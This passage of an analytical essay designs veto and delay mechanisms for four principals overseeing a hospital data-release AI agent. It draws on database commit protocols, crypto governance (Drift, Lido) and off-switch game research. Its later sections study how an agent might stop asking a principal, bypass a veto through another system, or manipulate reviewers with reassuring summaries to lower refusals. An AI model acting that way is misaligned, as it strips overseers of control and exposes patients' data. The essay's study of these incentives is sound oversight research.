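It also would not apply to the hospitals' agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that the Act has no legal category for agents and regulates AI systems by what they are used for. An agent that releases health data therefore does not need two human signatures merely because it acts on its own.

### How databases reach unanimous consent

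Database engineers solved a mechanical version of this problem decades ago. A transaction is a group of changes that must all take effect or all fail. If a bank moves money between accounts on two machines, one machine must not subtract the money while the other fails to add it. A study that links records from three hospitals has the same problem, because two hospitals' records without the third may be useless to the researcher but still put the patients at risk.

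The usual solution is two-phase commit, which *Fast Commitment for Geo-Distributed Transactions via Decentralized Co-coordinators* (2023) describes as widely used in distributed databases. In the first phase, one machine, the coordinator, sends every participant a request to prepare. A participant that can carry out its part saves what it needs and replies that it is prepared, and one that cannot aborts. In the second phase, the coordinator sends all participants an instruction to commit if every one of them has prepared, and to abort otherwise.

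Each participant can therefore veto the change only until it replies, after which it must wait for the coordinator's decision. This is harmless in a database, where the participant has only checked whether it can make the change. But a hospital might learn something new after signing, so a system for people should let a principal withdraw its signature until the last signature arrives.

A participant that never replies can stop the whole transaction. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, explain that the coordinator normally waits for a set time and then aborts, which treats silence as refusal. Without a time limit, everyone would wait indefinitely. According to *The Computer System Trail* (2026), if a participant fails later but before the commit phase, the coordinator cannot finish until that participant restarts.

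The coordinator is a bigger weakness. If it fails after every participant has prepared, the participants cannot find out whether it had decided to commit, so they can neither go ahead nor give up until somebody repairs the coordinator. In the hospital case, all four principals would have signed and none would know whether the records had gone out.

Engineers have tried to remove this weakness by adding a third phase, in which all participants acknowledge the decision before anyone carries it out, or by appointing a new coordinator when the old one fails. Gray and Lamport knew of no such protocol that had both a complete algorithm and a proof that it met a clear standard of correctness. They note that one well-known textbook does not explain what a participant should do when two machines both claim to be the coordinator.

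Paxos Commit spreads the coordinator's record over several machines. It uses Paxos, an algorithm that lets a group of machines agree on a value as long as a majority are working. With 2*F* + 1 machines keeping the record, the system survives the failure of any *F*, so three machines tolerate one failure. The group stores each participant's answer separately, and the transaction commits only if every stored answer is "prepared".

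Paxos Commit also suits vetoes because it can treat a principal's silence as a refusal but never as consent. If a participant does not answer, the machine leading the process can propose "aborted" on its behalf so that the others can stop waiting, but it can never supply "prepared" for a participant that has not sent it.

The added overhead is small. For four participants, with the record-keeping machines at the participants' own sites, Gray and Lamport's formulas give 13 messages between sites and five message delays, compared with nine and four for two-phase commit. One more message delay is negligible when a reviewer takes two hours. The hospitals could run three of these machines between them so that no single breakdown would leave a release in doubt.

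Paxos Commit cannot speed up the principals. If the panel's machine is down, the transaction still aborts, because the algorithm guarantees a decision but not approval. Gray and Lamport also assume that a faulty machine stops working rather than sending false messages. An agent that misreports which principals have signed violates that assumption, which is a good reason not to have the agent count the signatures.

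### What a signature commits its signer to

Two thefts from cryptocurrency companies, which rely heavily on joint signatures, show how a threshold can work exactly as designed and protect nobody.

Drift, a trading platform, said it lost about $280 million on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), a later analysis by the security firm BlockSec, puts the loss at $285.3 million. A five-member Security Council controlled the platform's settings, and any two members could approve a change. Two members had signed, apparently without understanding what they were approving. The other three could not have stopped the change even together, because under a 2-of-5 rule four members must refuse to block one.

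Anyone whose signature the change did not need had no time to object either. Drift had set the delay between approval and execution to zero, according to BlockSec and the research firm Four Pillars, so the second approval committed the change.

The signatures also never expired, because the council members had signed with a feature that keeps a transaction valid indefinitely. Ordinary transactions on Solana, the network Drift runs on, lapse after about 90 seconds, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*. Garcia (2026), in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million from Solana*, reports that the council's transactions ran weeks after it had approved them. BlockSec adds that a member cannot simply withdraw such a signature. Whoever controls a separate account on the network has to cancel it.

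An expiry date would have limited the damage, but 90 seconds is too short for signers who answer at human speed. If four principals each take two hours on average to answer, the gap between the first signature and the fourth averages 3.7 hours. All four would sign within 90 seconds of one another about twice in a million requests, which helps to explain why people use signatures that do not expire. An expiry of ten hours would be enough for 98% of the releases that all four approve. If the panel takes 24 hours on average, three days would be enough for about 95%. Either limit is far safer than none, because a signature given in March should not still count toward a release in May.

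The council's two signatures were also enough to hand over control of the platform and to loosen its limits on withdrawals. Changing a signature rule should require at least as many signatures as the decisions it governs. If any two of the four principals could change the rule, they could remove the panel's veto and release the records the same day. Changes to the rule, the list of signers or the release software should need all four signatures, even if an ordinary release needs fewer.

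Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost nearly $1.5 billion in February 2025, in what Garcia calls the largest crypto attack in history. Its signers approved a different transaction from the one their screens showed. Requiring more signatures does not help if all the signers read the same false screen, because even careful signers will then make the same mistake.

The remedy is to tie each signature to a specific action. In the hospital case, software at each principal would compute a fingerprint of the exact file the agent proposes to send. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The reviewer's signature would cover the fingerprint, the recipient and the expiry date. Just before the release, the counting program would compute the fingerprint again and stop if it did not match the signed one. Each principal would also need its own software to display the file.

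These steps add seconds to a release. They guarantee that the principals approved the file that went out, but not that they understood it, so a reviewer can still sign the correct fingerprint of a table that identifies patients.

### A few to approve, any one to cancel

Under a plain threshold, the number of principals needed to approve a release and the number needed to block it always add up to *n* + 1, so lowering one raises the other. The principals can separate the two powers by letting a small quorum approve the release and having the software hold it for a fixed time, during which any one principal can cancel it. For example, two of four principals could approve a release that any one of the four could then cancel.

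Suppose the software tells all four principals about each request at once and releases the records ten hours later if two have signed and nobody has cancelled. The table compares this rule with the plain thresholds, assuming no cancellations and no backlog.

| Rule | Average wait if the panel takes 2 hours | Average wait if the panel takes 24 hours | Panel's refusal stops the release | Panel's silence stops the release |
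|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four sign | 4.2 hours | 24.4 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Any three sign | 2.2 hours | 3.4 hours | No | No |
| Two sign, any one can cancel | 10 hours | 10 hours | Yes, if it arrives within ten hours | No |

The split design is slower than unanimity when everyone answers promptly, because the hold lasts ten hours even if all four principals are content after three hours. The software could shorten the hold by releasing the records as soon as all four have signed. The split design's main advantage is that the wait has a fixed limit when one principal is slow or absent, so a lost key or a vacant office no longer stops every release.

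The split design gains that advantage by weakening the slow principal's veto. A panel that takes 24 hours on average answers within ten hours only 34% of the time, so it would miss about two in three of the releases it wanted to cancel. Under unanimity it would miss none, because no release could proceed without its approval. The split design therefore suits principals who can watch the pipeline closely and want to intervene rarely, but it is a poor fit for a volunteer panel unless the hold is much longer.

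It also saves less reviewing than it seems to. With two signatures per release instead of four, the reviewers could approve 64 requests a day instead of 32, but only by spending all their hours on approvals. No one would then have time to check what the other principals had approved, and without those checks, the right to cancel would be a formal veto at best.

A hospital or the agent could also resubmit a release the day after the panel cancels it and hope that the panel misses it. With a 34% chance of answering in time, the panel would catch the same request three times in a row in only 4% of cases. Under unanimity, a hospital gains nothing by trying again while the panel is silent. A cancelled release should stay cancelled until the principal that stopped it agrees to reopen it, and the software has to recognise the request even if the agent has reworded it or split it into smaller tables.

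Cancelling should also take one person and one step. If the panel's reviewer needs a colleague's countersignature to cancel, the panel's own veto becomes slower. By the formula above, if two people each take a day on average to sign, getting both signatures takes 36 hours on average.

The principals can set different rules for different kinds of access. Downloads, which nobody can take back, could need all four signatures. For access to the secure environment, which the principals can still close, two signatures and a right to cancel would probably be enough, and a mistake during the panel's absence would do much less harm.

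## Delay windows and the meaning of silence

A single principal can cancel a release during a timelock, an enforced delay between approval and execution. The software announces the release to all four principals, waits for a fixed time, and sends the records if nobody has objected. The agent cannot shorten this wait however fast it works, so the timelock restores the veto window that automation removed. Drift had set its delay to zero, which left no time for a veto.

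A challenge period also makes an action wait, but an objector has to prove that something is wrong. Optimistic rollups use one when they process transactions away from a main blockchain, such as Ethereum, and post the results to it in batches. The main chain accepts each batch as correct unless somebody proves an error during the challenge period, which commonly lasts several days, according to *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026). This works because a computer can check whether a transaction followed the rules. The four principals need a timelock instead, because no computer can check whether the patients' panel is right to object to a release.

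Rollups are still a useful model for where to put the delay. Actions inside a rollup may confirm quickly, while withdrawals to the main chain have to wait. The hospitals could likewise use a short window for actions inside the secure environment and a long one for downloads.

### Choosing the length

For *n* principals whose waits average *m* hours, the earlier formula for the chance that all of them can answer within *W* hours becomes (1 − e^(−*W*/*m*))ⁿ. Setting this equal to a target *q* and solving for *W* gives

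*W* = −*m* ln(1 − *q*^(1/*n*)).

For the four principals, with *m* = 2 and a target of 95%, the window is 8.7 hours. If the panel takes 24 hours on average and the hospitals still take two hours, the panel alone determines the window's length.

| Chance that all four can answer | Window if everyone takes 2 hours | Window if the panel takes 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.3 hours | 55 hours |
| 95% | 8.7 hours | 72 hours |
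| 99% | 12.0 hours | 111 hours |
| 99.9% | 16.6 hours | 166 hours |

Each tenfold cut in missed deadlines adds about 4.6 hours to the delay window when everyone is quick and 55 hours when the panel is slow. The number of principals matters much less. Eight quick principals would need a 10.1-hour window to meet the 95% target, only 1.4 hours longer than four principals would need.

The principals should count these hours in working time, and the figures again assume that there is no backlog.

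If the software ends the wait as soon as all four principals have approved, the average wait under an 8.7-hour window falls to 4.1 hours. With the slow panel and a 72-hour window, it falls to about 23 hours.

The principals could instead set the length by weighing the cost of waiting against the harm of a missed veto. Suppose each hour of delay costs *c*, the panel objects to a share *p* of releases, and each release it fails to stop does harm *h*. The expected cost per release is

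*cW* + *ph*e^(−*W*/*m*),

which is lowest at *W* = *m* ln(*ph*/(*mc*)). With *c* = 0.01, *p* = 0.05 and *h* = 8, the best window for a panel that answers after two hours is six hours, and the panel can stop 95% of the releases it objects to. If the panel takes 24 hours, the best window is 12.3 hours and it can stop only 40%. The three days it really needs would cost nearly twice as much as having no window at all.

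This calculation has the same fault as the weighted sum, because enough convenience for researchers outweighs the panel's refusal. Principals who want equal vetoes should first agree on what chance of answering each of them is owed, and then accept the resulting delay.

Designers of rollups worry instead that an attacker will delay an objection. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) explains that designers of existing protocols set the challenge period to withstand a very strong attacker who controls which blocks of transactions Ethereum accepts. The period must be long enough for an honest objection to get through despite the attacker, and no result can become final until it ends. *Dave* (2024), a procedure for settling disputes in rollups, allows for an attacker who blocks messages for a total of one week, either all at once or in several stretches.

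In the hospital case, the agent itself could keep the panel from responding, for example if it sends the panel's notices to an old address. The delay window should therefore start when the panel's own software acknowledges the request, and the notice should go through a channel the agent does not control.

### Silence as consent or as refusal

Under a timelock, a principal that stays silent lets the release through. The principals could reverse this default, so that the records stay where they are unless all four approve before the deadline.

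Whether silence counts as consent or refusal determines who loses out when an answer is late. Suppose the window is 8.7 hours and the panel takes 24 hours on average, missing 70% of its deadlines. It objects to five releases in every 100. If silence counts as consent, 3.5 of those five go out against its wishes. If silence counts as refusal, none do, but the panel's lateness stops 66.5 of the 95 releases it would have accepted.

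Refusal is the better default here if an unwanted release does more than 19 times as much harm as a wanted release does good (95 ÷ 5). This threshold does not depend on how slow the panel is, because a slower panel increases both kinds of error in the same proportion. The principals can therefore choose the default before they know how quickly the panel will answer, based on the stakes alone.

This sum understates the case for treating silence as refusal, for two reasons. The hospitals can resubmit a release that lapsed, but nobody can take back a downloaded file. The sum also leaves out any link between the panel's silence and its opinion. If the panel takes longest over the requests that trouble it, silence is a sign that it may object.

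But treating silence as refusal gives an absent party great power. A panel on holiday stops every release, and a panel that wants to obstruct can ignore its messages without having to defend a refusal. Treating silence as consent has the opposite weakness, because a request that the hospitals submit on a Friday evening can be approved before the panel reads it.

The default also affects who has a reason to fix delays. If silence counts as refusal, the hospitals lose research every time the panel is late, so they might pay for a reviewer to help the panel. They don't have that reason if silence counts as consent, because late answers do not hurt them.

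The principals could also agree on a smaller default action. If nobody answers a download request, for instance, the agent could open access to the secure environment instead. The panel would have to accept this rule in advance, because it can veto that access too. A stricter rule would freeze the request until somebody answers, as the MPAC protocol does with unresolved conflicts.

### A slow principal or an absent one

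Software cannot reliably distinguish a slow principal from one that has stopped answering. This problem arises even among machines. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson considered a group of computers that must agree on a single yes-or-no answer. Messages always arrive eventually but may take any length of time, and one computer may stop without warning. The three proved that no procedure without random choices can guarantee a decision under these conditions.

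The proof considers the group while both answers are still possible. To decide, the group would have to reach a step where the answer depends on what one particular computer does next. If that computer falls silent at that step, the others must be able to decide without it, since it may have failed. But it may only be slow, and may already have taken the step that settles the answer the other way. An unlucky order of messages can therefore keep the group undecided forever.

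The hospitals face a simpler version of this problem. After ten hours without an answer, the panel's reviewer may have left her job, or she may be about to refuse. The agent has received the same messages in both cases, so any rule it follows must treat them alike. It may wait forever if it holds out for an answer, but it may override a veto if it sends the records without one.

A deadline ends the wait by adding a clock, which Fischer, Lynch and Paterson had left out of their model. The principals still can't tell whether the panel is slow or absent, so they have to choose a default. Paxos, the algorithm behind the commit procedure that could count the principals' signatures, makes a similar compromise. It never lets two machines reach contradictory decisions, but it is guaranteed to reach a decision only if messages eventually arrive within a reasonable time.

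The panel's software can automatically confirm every few minutes that it is running, which rules out a broken connection but does not show that anybody is reading. A principal that knows it will be away can help more by announcing its absence, and the others can agree in advance to pause the delay window until it returns.

### Mergers and the NATO procedure

For decades, lawmakers have specified what happens when an agency doesn't respond. In the United States, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, then wait, usually for 30 days. If the agencies do nothing in that time, the companies may merge. If the agencies need longer, they can issue a "second request" for documents, which normally extends the wait until 30 days after both companies have complied.

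The agencies can also end the wait early when a merger looks harmless. They suspended this practice from February 2021 until 2025, and during that time even mergers that raised no concerns generally had to wait out the full period. The hospitals would face the same needless delays with a timelock that always ran its full length.

In the United States, the agencies can still sue to undo a merger after the waiting period, so their silence is not final approval. Silence has more effect under the EU's Merger Regulation, which deems a merger approved if the European Commission misses its deadline. The Commission has 25 working days for its first review, or 35 in some cases, and between 90 and 125 for an in-depth one. It can suspend the deadline when the companies fail to supply information it needs, so they cannot get approval by stalling.

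Both systems put the burden of answering on a public authority with professional staff and a legal duty to review mergers. That is reasonable for such a body, but a volunteer panel is much less able to bear the burden. The rule about missing information would still suit the panel well. Its window should not start until the agent has supplied everything a reviewer needs, including any earlier tables for the same researcher.

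NATO decides by consensus, which gives every member a veto, and for many decisions it treats silence as consent. The secretary general circulates a draft with a deadline, and the draft is adopted unless a member "breaks silence" by objecting in time. A single objection sends it back for discussion. Every member keeps a permanent delegation at the Brussels headquarters whose job includes reading these drafts, so a government is unlikely to miss one by accident. Silence also lets a government accept a decision that it would rather not endorse in public.

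In February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, the secretary general used the procedure for a proposal to start planning the defence of Turkey. France, Belgium and Germany objected, and the proposal stalled. Six days later, Belgium and Germany joined the other members in approving the planning in a different body, the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat and so could not use its veto. The hospitals' agent could bypass a veto in a similar way by sending records through another office's system, so the veto has to cover the records wherever they are, rather than one approval process.

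### A window that grows with opposition

A fixed window stays the same length however many people a proposal worries. Lido, a service built on Ethereum, uses a window that lengthens as more people object. Ethereum users can stake its currency, ether, by locking it up to help run the network in return for rewards. Lido does this for them and gives them a token called stETH that represents their deposit. The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* reported that Lido managed over a quarter of all staked ether.

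Holders of another token, LDO, vote on changes to Lido's software as members of the Lido DAO, an organisation whose votes take effect through code. The stETH holders have no vote there, yet a bad change could cost them their deposits. They can leave, but *LDO+stETH dual governance (continuation)* explains why a fixed timelock would not give them enough time. Anyone who stops staking joins a single queue for all of Ethereum, and the wait can vary by orders of magnitude. Many holders have also put their stETH into lending services and need time to get it back. Most holders would not recognise a dangerous proposal until somebody explained it.

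Lido's answer, called Dual Governance, went live on 4 July 2025. Objectors lock their stETH in an escrow, an account that holds it under fixed rules, and the software lengthens the delay according to how much they lock. Lido's *Governance Stack* gives the current settings:

- Every proposal waits at least three days, and then another 24 hours before it can take effect.
- Once objectors have locked more than 1% of all stETH, the software blocks proposals for five to 45 days.
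- Above 10%, it blocks them until the objectors have left.

Between the two thresholds the window grows in a straight line. With *R* as the share of stETH that objectors have locked, the formula that sam, pshe and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Governance mechanism design*, set out gives

*T*(*R*) = 5 + 40 × (*R* − 1%)/(10% − 1%) days.

Opposition of 5.5% therefore delays the proposal by 25 days, and each further percentage point adds about four and a half days. A small, alert minority can start the delay at 1%, which gives everyone else time to find out what the proposal would do.

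The 10% rule, which Lido calls a rage quit, takes effect only if objectors still have more than 10% locked when the 45 days end. Until then, the LDO holders can cancel the proposal and the objectors can take their tokens back. If neither side gives way, the software converts the objectors' stETH back into ether and blocks the LDO holders' decisions until the conversion is finished. The proposal can then go ahead for everyone who stayed.

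Dual Governance lets stETH holders delay a proposal and leave before it takes effect. People often call this a veto, but strictly it isn't one, because holders cannot cancel the proposal. The panel's equivalent would be a right to remove its patients' records from the shared system before a release. That might protect the patients as well as a veto would, provided the removal finished in time and no copies remained elsewhere.

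Lido handles routine decisions differently, through a procedure called Easy Track. Certain committees can propose things like grants within an agreed budget, and a proposal passes after 72 hours unless holders of 0.5% of all LDO object. Because silence counts as consent, small decisions can pass without asking thousands of people to vote on each one. According to *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, even the vote that launched Dual Governance passed with votes from only 5.35% of the LDO supply and almost none against. A rule that counted silence as refusal would have blocked that proposal and nearly every other one.

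### What the design review proved

Before launch, Lido hired Runtime Verification, a company that specialises in mathematical proofs about software, to check the timing. Using a simplified model of the system, the company proved that objectors who act soon enough get the time the design promises them (Runtime Verification, 2024).

In symbols, a proposal arrives at time *t*ₚ and the base delay is *T*ₘᵢₙ, now three days. Take any two times *t*₁ and *t*₂ with

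*t*₁ ≤ *t*ₚ + *T*ₘᵢₙ ≤ *t*₂.

If the locked share never falls below some level *R*ₘᵢₙ between *t*₁ and *t*₂, and if

*t*₂ ≤ *t*ₚ + *T*(*R*ₘᵢₙ),

then nobody can execute the proposal at or before *t*₂. For example, if objectors lock 5.5% on the second day and keep it there, the proposal cannot take effect before day 25, counted from its submission. If they have locked nothing by the end of the third day, the guarantee gives them no extra time.

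A second proof sets an upper limit on the delay when no rage quit occurs. Runtime Verification's *Timing Analysis of Dual Governance States* (2024) adds up the longest possible stay in each phase. It adds five hours and a three-day closing phase to the base delay and the growing window. The closing phase lets everyone see that the block is about to end. Not counting the final 24 hours, a 1% opposition can hold up a proposal for at most 11 days and five hours, and an opposition just under 10% can do so for at most 51 days and five hours. A rage quit has no such limit, because its length depends on Ethereum's queue.

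The proofs concern timing, but objectors still have to notice a proposal, understand it and gather 1% of all stETH within three days. Two outside teams, 20squares and CollectifDAO, modelled and simulated this before launch, and the Lido Analytics workstream's *Dual Governance* summarises their results. CollectifDAO found that objectors reached the first threshold much less often once it rose above 1.5%. Many holders keep their stETH with exchanges or lending services and cannot lock it immediately. When the slowest of them took up to 30 days, a second threshold of 12.5% was already much harder to reach.

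20squares concluded that the mechanism works mostly as intended against plainly malicious proposals but may not when a proposal's consequences are unclear. The second case matters for the hospitals because their most dangerous request is for a table that looks harmless. 20squares recommended a lower first threshold and a longer minimum window, but Lido kept the original values.

No public test of the mechanism seems to have settled these doubts. Lido's overview, *Dual Governance*, lists no occasion when objectors reached 1%, though its timeline stops at the launch. Lido's contributors debated the system again in 2026 without mentioning one. Lido's *Dual Governance 101* argues that the mechanism deters attacks even if nobody ever triggers it. That is plausible, but the mechanism would also have gone unused if no one had tried an attack, or if objectors had been too slow to respond to one.

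That 2026 debate was about an emergency committee's power to override Dual Governance. Once four of its seven members have declared an emergency, any five can switch Dual Governance off and return full control to the LDO holders. Three of the seven work on Lido, so they would need two outsiders to reach five. The power was due to expire in June 2026, and the proposal was to extend it for a year because AI tools were finding more and more flaws in similar software. That is a good reason, but the stETH holders' protection also depends on how those seven people behave.

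### Objecting in order to delay

Anyone who can delay decisions can also use that power to obstruct, and the drafts of Dual Governance describe several ways to do this. In one, an attacker could use a flash loan, which is taken out and repaid within a single transaction, to lock 1% of all stETH and immediately unlock it. This would still delay every decision for days, at almost no cost to the attacker. Sam and colleagues responded by requiring objectors to leave their tokens in the escrow for at least five hours.

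An attacker can also divide a large holding into parts and add a new one each time the block is about to end. The design review shows that this no longer gains anything beyond the stated limits, because the total delay depends on the highest share that anyone locks during a dispute, however the attacker spreads the tokens over time.

Locking tokens is meant to impose a cost on holders who object. In September 2024, when Lido was worth $33 billion, 1% of it came to $330 million. Locked tokens continue to earn rewards, so the cost to their owners is being unable to sell or lend them for a while. *LDO+stETH dual governance (continuation)* considers letting holders object merely by proving what they own, but rejects the idea because obstruction would then be essentially free.

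The price also keeps out honest objectors who cannot pay it, and it may do little to deter a wealthy obstructor. CollectifDAO advised lengthening the five-hour lock to several days, partly to stop people from changing sides for a bribe at the last minute. The Lido Analytics workstream later raised the maximum lock the software would accept from 24 hours to 48 days, but left the lock itself at five hours.

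Dual Governance also limits repeated objections with a cooldown. Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance* explains that for five hours after each block, pending proposals can go through even if opposition is still above 1%. An objector with just over 1% could block decisions for about eight days, but would then have to let the waiting proposals pass before starting again. Larger objectors who try to repeat a rage quit have to wait longer each time for their ether, starting at 60 days and rising by 15 days per attempt up to 180.

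LDO holders could have exploited the cooldown by timing a harmful proposal to become ready just as it began, when objectors could not stop it. Sam and colleagues therefore cut the cooldown from a day to five hours. Another rule excludes proposals that arrived after the dispute started, so each proposal still faces its own full window.

Even a well-designed block can get stuck if a fault stops withdrawals during a rage quit. The objectors cannot leave, so the block cannot end, and the LDO holders cannot install the repair. Lido DAO's *LIP-28* sets up a tiebreaker committee for this case, made up of three groups of outsiders. The committee can push a blocked proposal through if two of the groups agree.

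The four principals should be careful about borrowing these limits. Under a cooldown, records would go out despite the panel's refusal, which contradicts the veto in its charter. Charging for objections would fall hardest on the principal with the least money. Since each principal can refuse a release outright, none needs to object repeatedly to stop it.

Requests for more time are the more likely problem. A reviewer who cannot finish before the deadline will probably veto the release to be safe, so it makes sense to let her extend the window. If four principals each add a day, the release waits four extra days when the extensions run one after another, but only one when they run at the same time. The principals could also limit the total extra time. *Dave* does this with a chess clock, which limits a player's total time instead of the time for each move. The panel could have 60 extra hours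 a month, for example, to use on the few requests that trouble it most. Once the hours ran out, it would keep its veto but have to answer within the ordinary window.

A time limit on objections suits the decision to close a researcher's account after a leak, because a single hospital could otherwise block the closure indefinitely. The principals could let an objecting hospital delay the closure for an hour, after which the account closes unless all four agree to keep it open.

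## When an agent should stop and ask

A timelock delays every release equally, including the many that nobody would veto. An agent could avoid most of that delay by sending the safe releases immediately and asking the principals only about the doubtful ones. Researchers call this "deferral". Deferral works only if the agent can tell which releases are doubtful, and it lets the agent decide when a principal can use her veto.

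### What an answer is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides the basic model. A robot can take an action but does not know *U*, the action's value to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. The person knows *U* and, if she is rational, allows the action when *U* is positive and switches the robot off when *U* is negative.

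A robot that decides alone can expect a value of max(E[*U*], 0), where *U* is the action's value to the person and E is the average over everything the robot considers possible. A robot that asks can expect E[max(*U*, 0)], because the person stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Asking is therefore never worse, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm.

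In this model the answer is free. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the main result depends on that. If waiting costs *c*, asking pays only when

E[max(*U*, 0)] − *c* > max(E[*U*], 0).

Suppose a release is worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05, and the patients' panel knows which it is. If the agent releases without asking, the expected value is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. If it asks, the panel stops the harmful releases and the expected value rises to 9.5. The answer is worth 5, so the agent should ask as long as *c* is below 5.

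The panel takes two hours on average to answer, and the delay matters more when the agent could have done more work in that time.

| Cost of each hour's wait | *c* | Expected value if the agent asks | Expected value if it acts | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.5 | 4.5 | Ask |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5 | 4.5 | Ask |
| 3 | 6 | 3.5 | 4.5 | Act |
| 10 | 20 | −10.5 | 4.5 | Act |

If an agent becomes three times as fast, it loses three times as much work in each hour of waiting, so it moves from the top row to the third and stops asking, even though the panel and the releases have not changed. At 200 requests a day, the agent now lets out ten harmful releases daily that the panel would have stopped. It is still choosing the option with the higher expected value, so this is not a malfunction. The formula treats a veto as information to seek when waiting loses little work, so it has the same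 weakness as the weighted sum, in which enough benefit to others outweighs a refusal.

Confidence also makes an agent less likely to ask. If the agent puts the chance of harm at 1% instead of 5%, the answer is worth only 1, and the agent stops asking once *c* exceeds 1, even if the lower estimate is wrong.

One alternative is to rank the agent's objectives instead of adding them up. If respecting a veto ranks above finishing the task, no amount of time saved can outweigh it. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) mentions a scheme of this kind by Nayebi (2025), which provably keeps an agent open to correction without making it uncertain about what people want.

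### Principals who err or know less

Real principals make mistakes, and the value of asking them falls accordingly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out the general case. If the person approves a good action with probability *p*₊ and refuses a bad one with probability *p*₋, asking is worth

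P(good) × *p*₊ × average gain − P(bad) × (1 − *p*₋) × average loss.

For the release above, this comes to 9.5*p*₊ − 5(1 − *p*₋). Suppose a reviewer approves 97% of good releases and refuses 17% of harmful ones, about the rate of Anthropic's testers early in a session. Asking her is worth 5.07, only 0.57 more than acting alone. If she tires and refuses just 5% of harmful releases, asking is worth 4.47, slightly less than the 4.5 from acting alone, so the agent would do better not to ask even if she answered instantly.

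A poor reviewer gives the agent a reason to bypass her even when it is trying to serve her interests. Wängberg and colleagues describe this as a conflict over what is good for the person, and note that people may choose badly because they can't process the data fast enough, as in stock trading at millisecond speeds. In a fast pipeline, an agent that follows the formula could conclude that none of its principals is worth asking. But the charter doesn't make the panel's veto conditional on a good record.

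The agent may also know things the principal doesn't. Garber and colleagues give the example of a person who wants an agent to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
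| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, her best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on 1.0, which yields an average of (5 − 1)/4 = 1. If the agent instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, her average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

The agent's question leaves out what she needs to know. If the agent could tell her which code it had, it could safely leave every decision to her, and the average would be 2. Likewise, an agent that told the panel everything it knew about a release would no longer have this reason not to ask.

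Garber and colleagues prove that partial improvements, such as giving the person more information or letting the agent send her a limited message, can lead the agent to ask less often under the best policy. So if the hospitals improve the agent's risk summaries, they shouldn't assume that the agent will bring them more decisions.

### When a refusal counts only as a loss

In these models, an agent gains from a refusal because it may be wrong about what the principal wants. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an agent that sees no chance of being wrong about this. Clark calls a goal settled when the agent does not expect refusals to teach it anything about the goal or catch its mistakes.

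For such an agent, a veto is purely a cost. If *X** is what it could expect to achieve with no refusals, *v* the probability of a refusal and *L* the average loss from one, it can expect

*X** − *vL*.

This holds for nearly any goal that takes time to achieve, if the other quantities stay fixed while *v* changes. Suppose the hospitals' agent is certain that every release is worth +10, and the panel refuses 5% of them. The agent counts the refusals as a loss of 0.5 per release. In the earlier calculation, refusing the same 5% was a gain of 5.

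The settled agent would do better if *v* were lower. It could comply anyway, but Clark also lists other options, which are making itself indispensable, influencing the people who hold the veto, and removing them. The hospitals' agent could lower *v* just by writing more reassuring summaries. The panel would then use its veto less, even though it formally kept it. Clark argues that a benevolent goal does not rule out such manipulation. An agent devoted to the welfare of patients in general would lose very little, by its own measure, from manipulating the few people who review its requests.

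Clark's exception is an agent that is uncertain about its goal. If its uncertainty is well calibrated and the people overseeing it are reasonably rational, it prefers to leave the decision to them, as in the off-switch game.

Clark concedes that the central claim nearly follows from its definitions, and that researchers disagree about how common settled goals are. The incentive also matters only if the agent can weaken the veto and would gain more than it lost by doing so. The principals therefore can't use the argument to predict what the hospitals' agent would do, but it does give them a reason not to let their vetoes depend on the agent's doubts, which may fade. An agent that learns from approvals will see thousands of them, and each may make it surer that the next release is fine.

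### Choosing whom to ask

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the case of a second person to future work. With four principals, the agent has to estimate how likely each is to object and then decide which to ask.

Suppose a release is worth +10 if nobody would object and −100 if somebody would. The panel would object to 4% of releases, Hospital A to 0.8%, and Hospitals B and C to 0.1% each, and no two of them would object to the same release. Each question subtracts 0.5.

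| Principal | Chance of an objection | Expected harm prevented by asking | Does the agent ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 4% | 4.0 | Yes |
| Hospital A | 0.8% | 0.8 | Yes |
| Hospital B | 0.1% | 0.1 | No |
| Hospital C | 0.1% | 0.1 | No |

Hospitals B and C would each refuse one release every five working days, but the agent never asks them. They lose their vetoes because they seldom object, which is a poor reason to take a veto away. A wrong estimate is more dangerous, because if the agent wrongly puts the panel's chance of objecting at 0.4%, it stops asking the panel too, and eight releases a day go out that the panel would have refused.

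A pipeline may also contain several agents, each deciding separately whether to ask. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two agents and one human supervisor. When the agents' best actions do not depend on each other, both choose supervision for a range of beliefs. When the agents may have conflicting interests, the pattern is harder to predict, and in some cases an agent asks more often as the supervisor becomes less rational. Testing each agent separately may therefore not show how often the whole pipeline will ask.

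### Learning whom to ask

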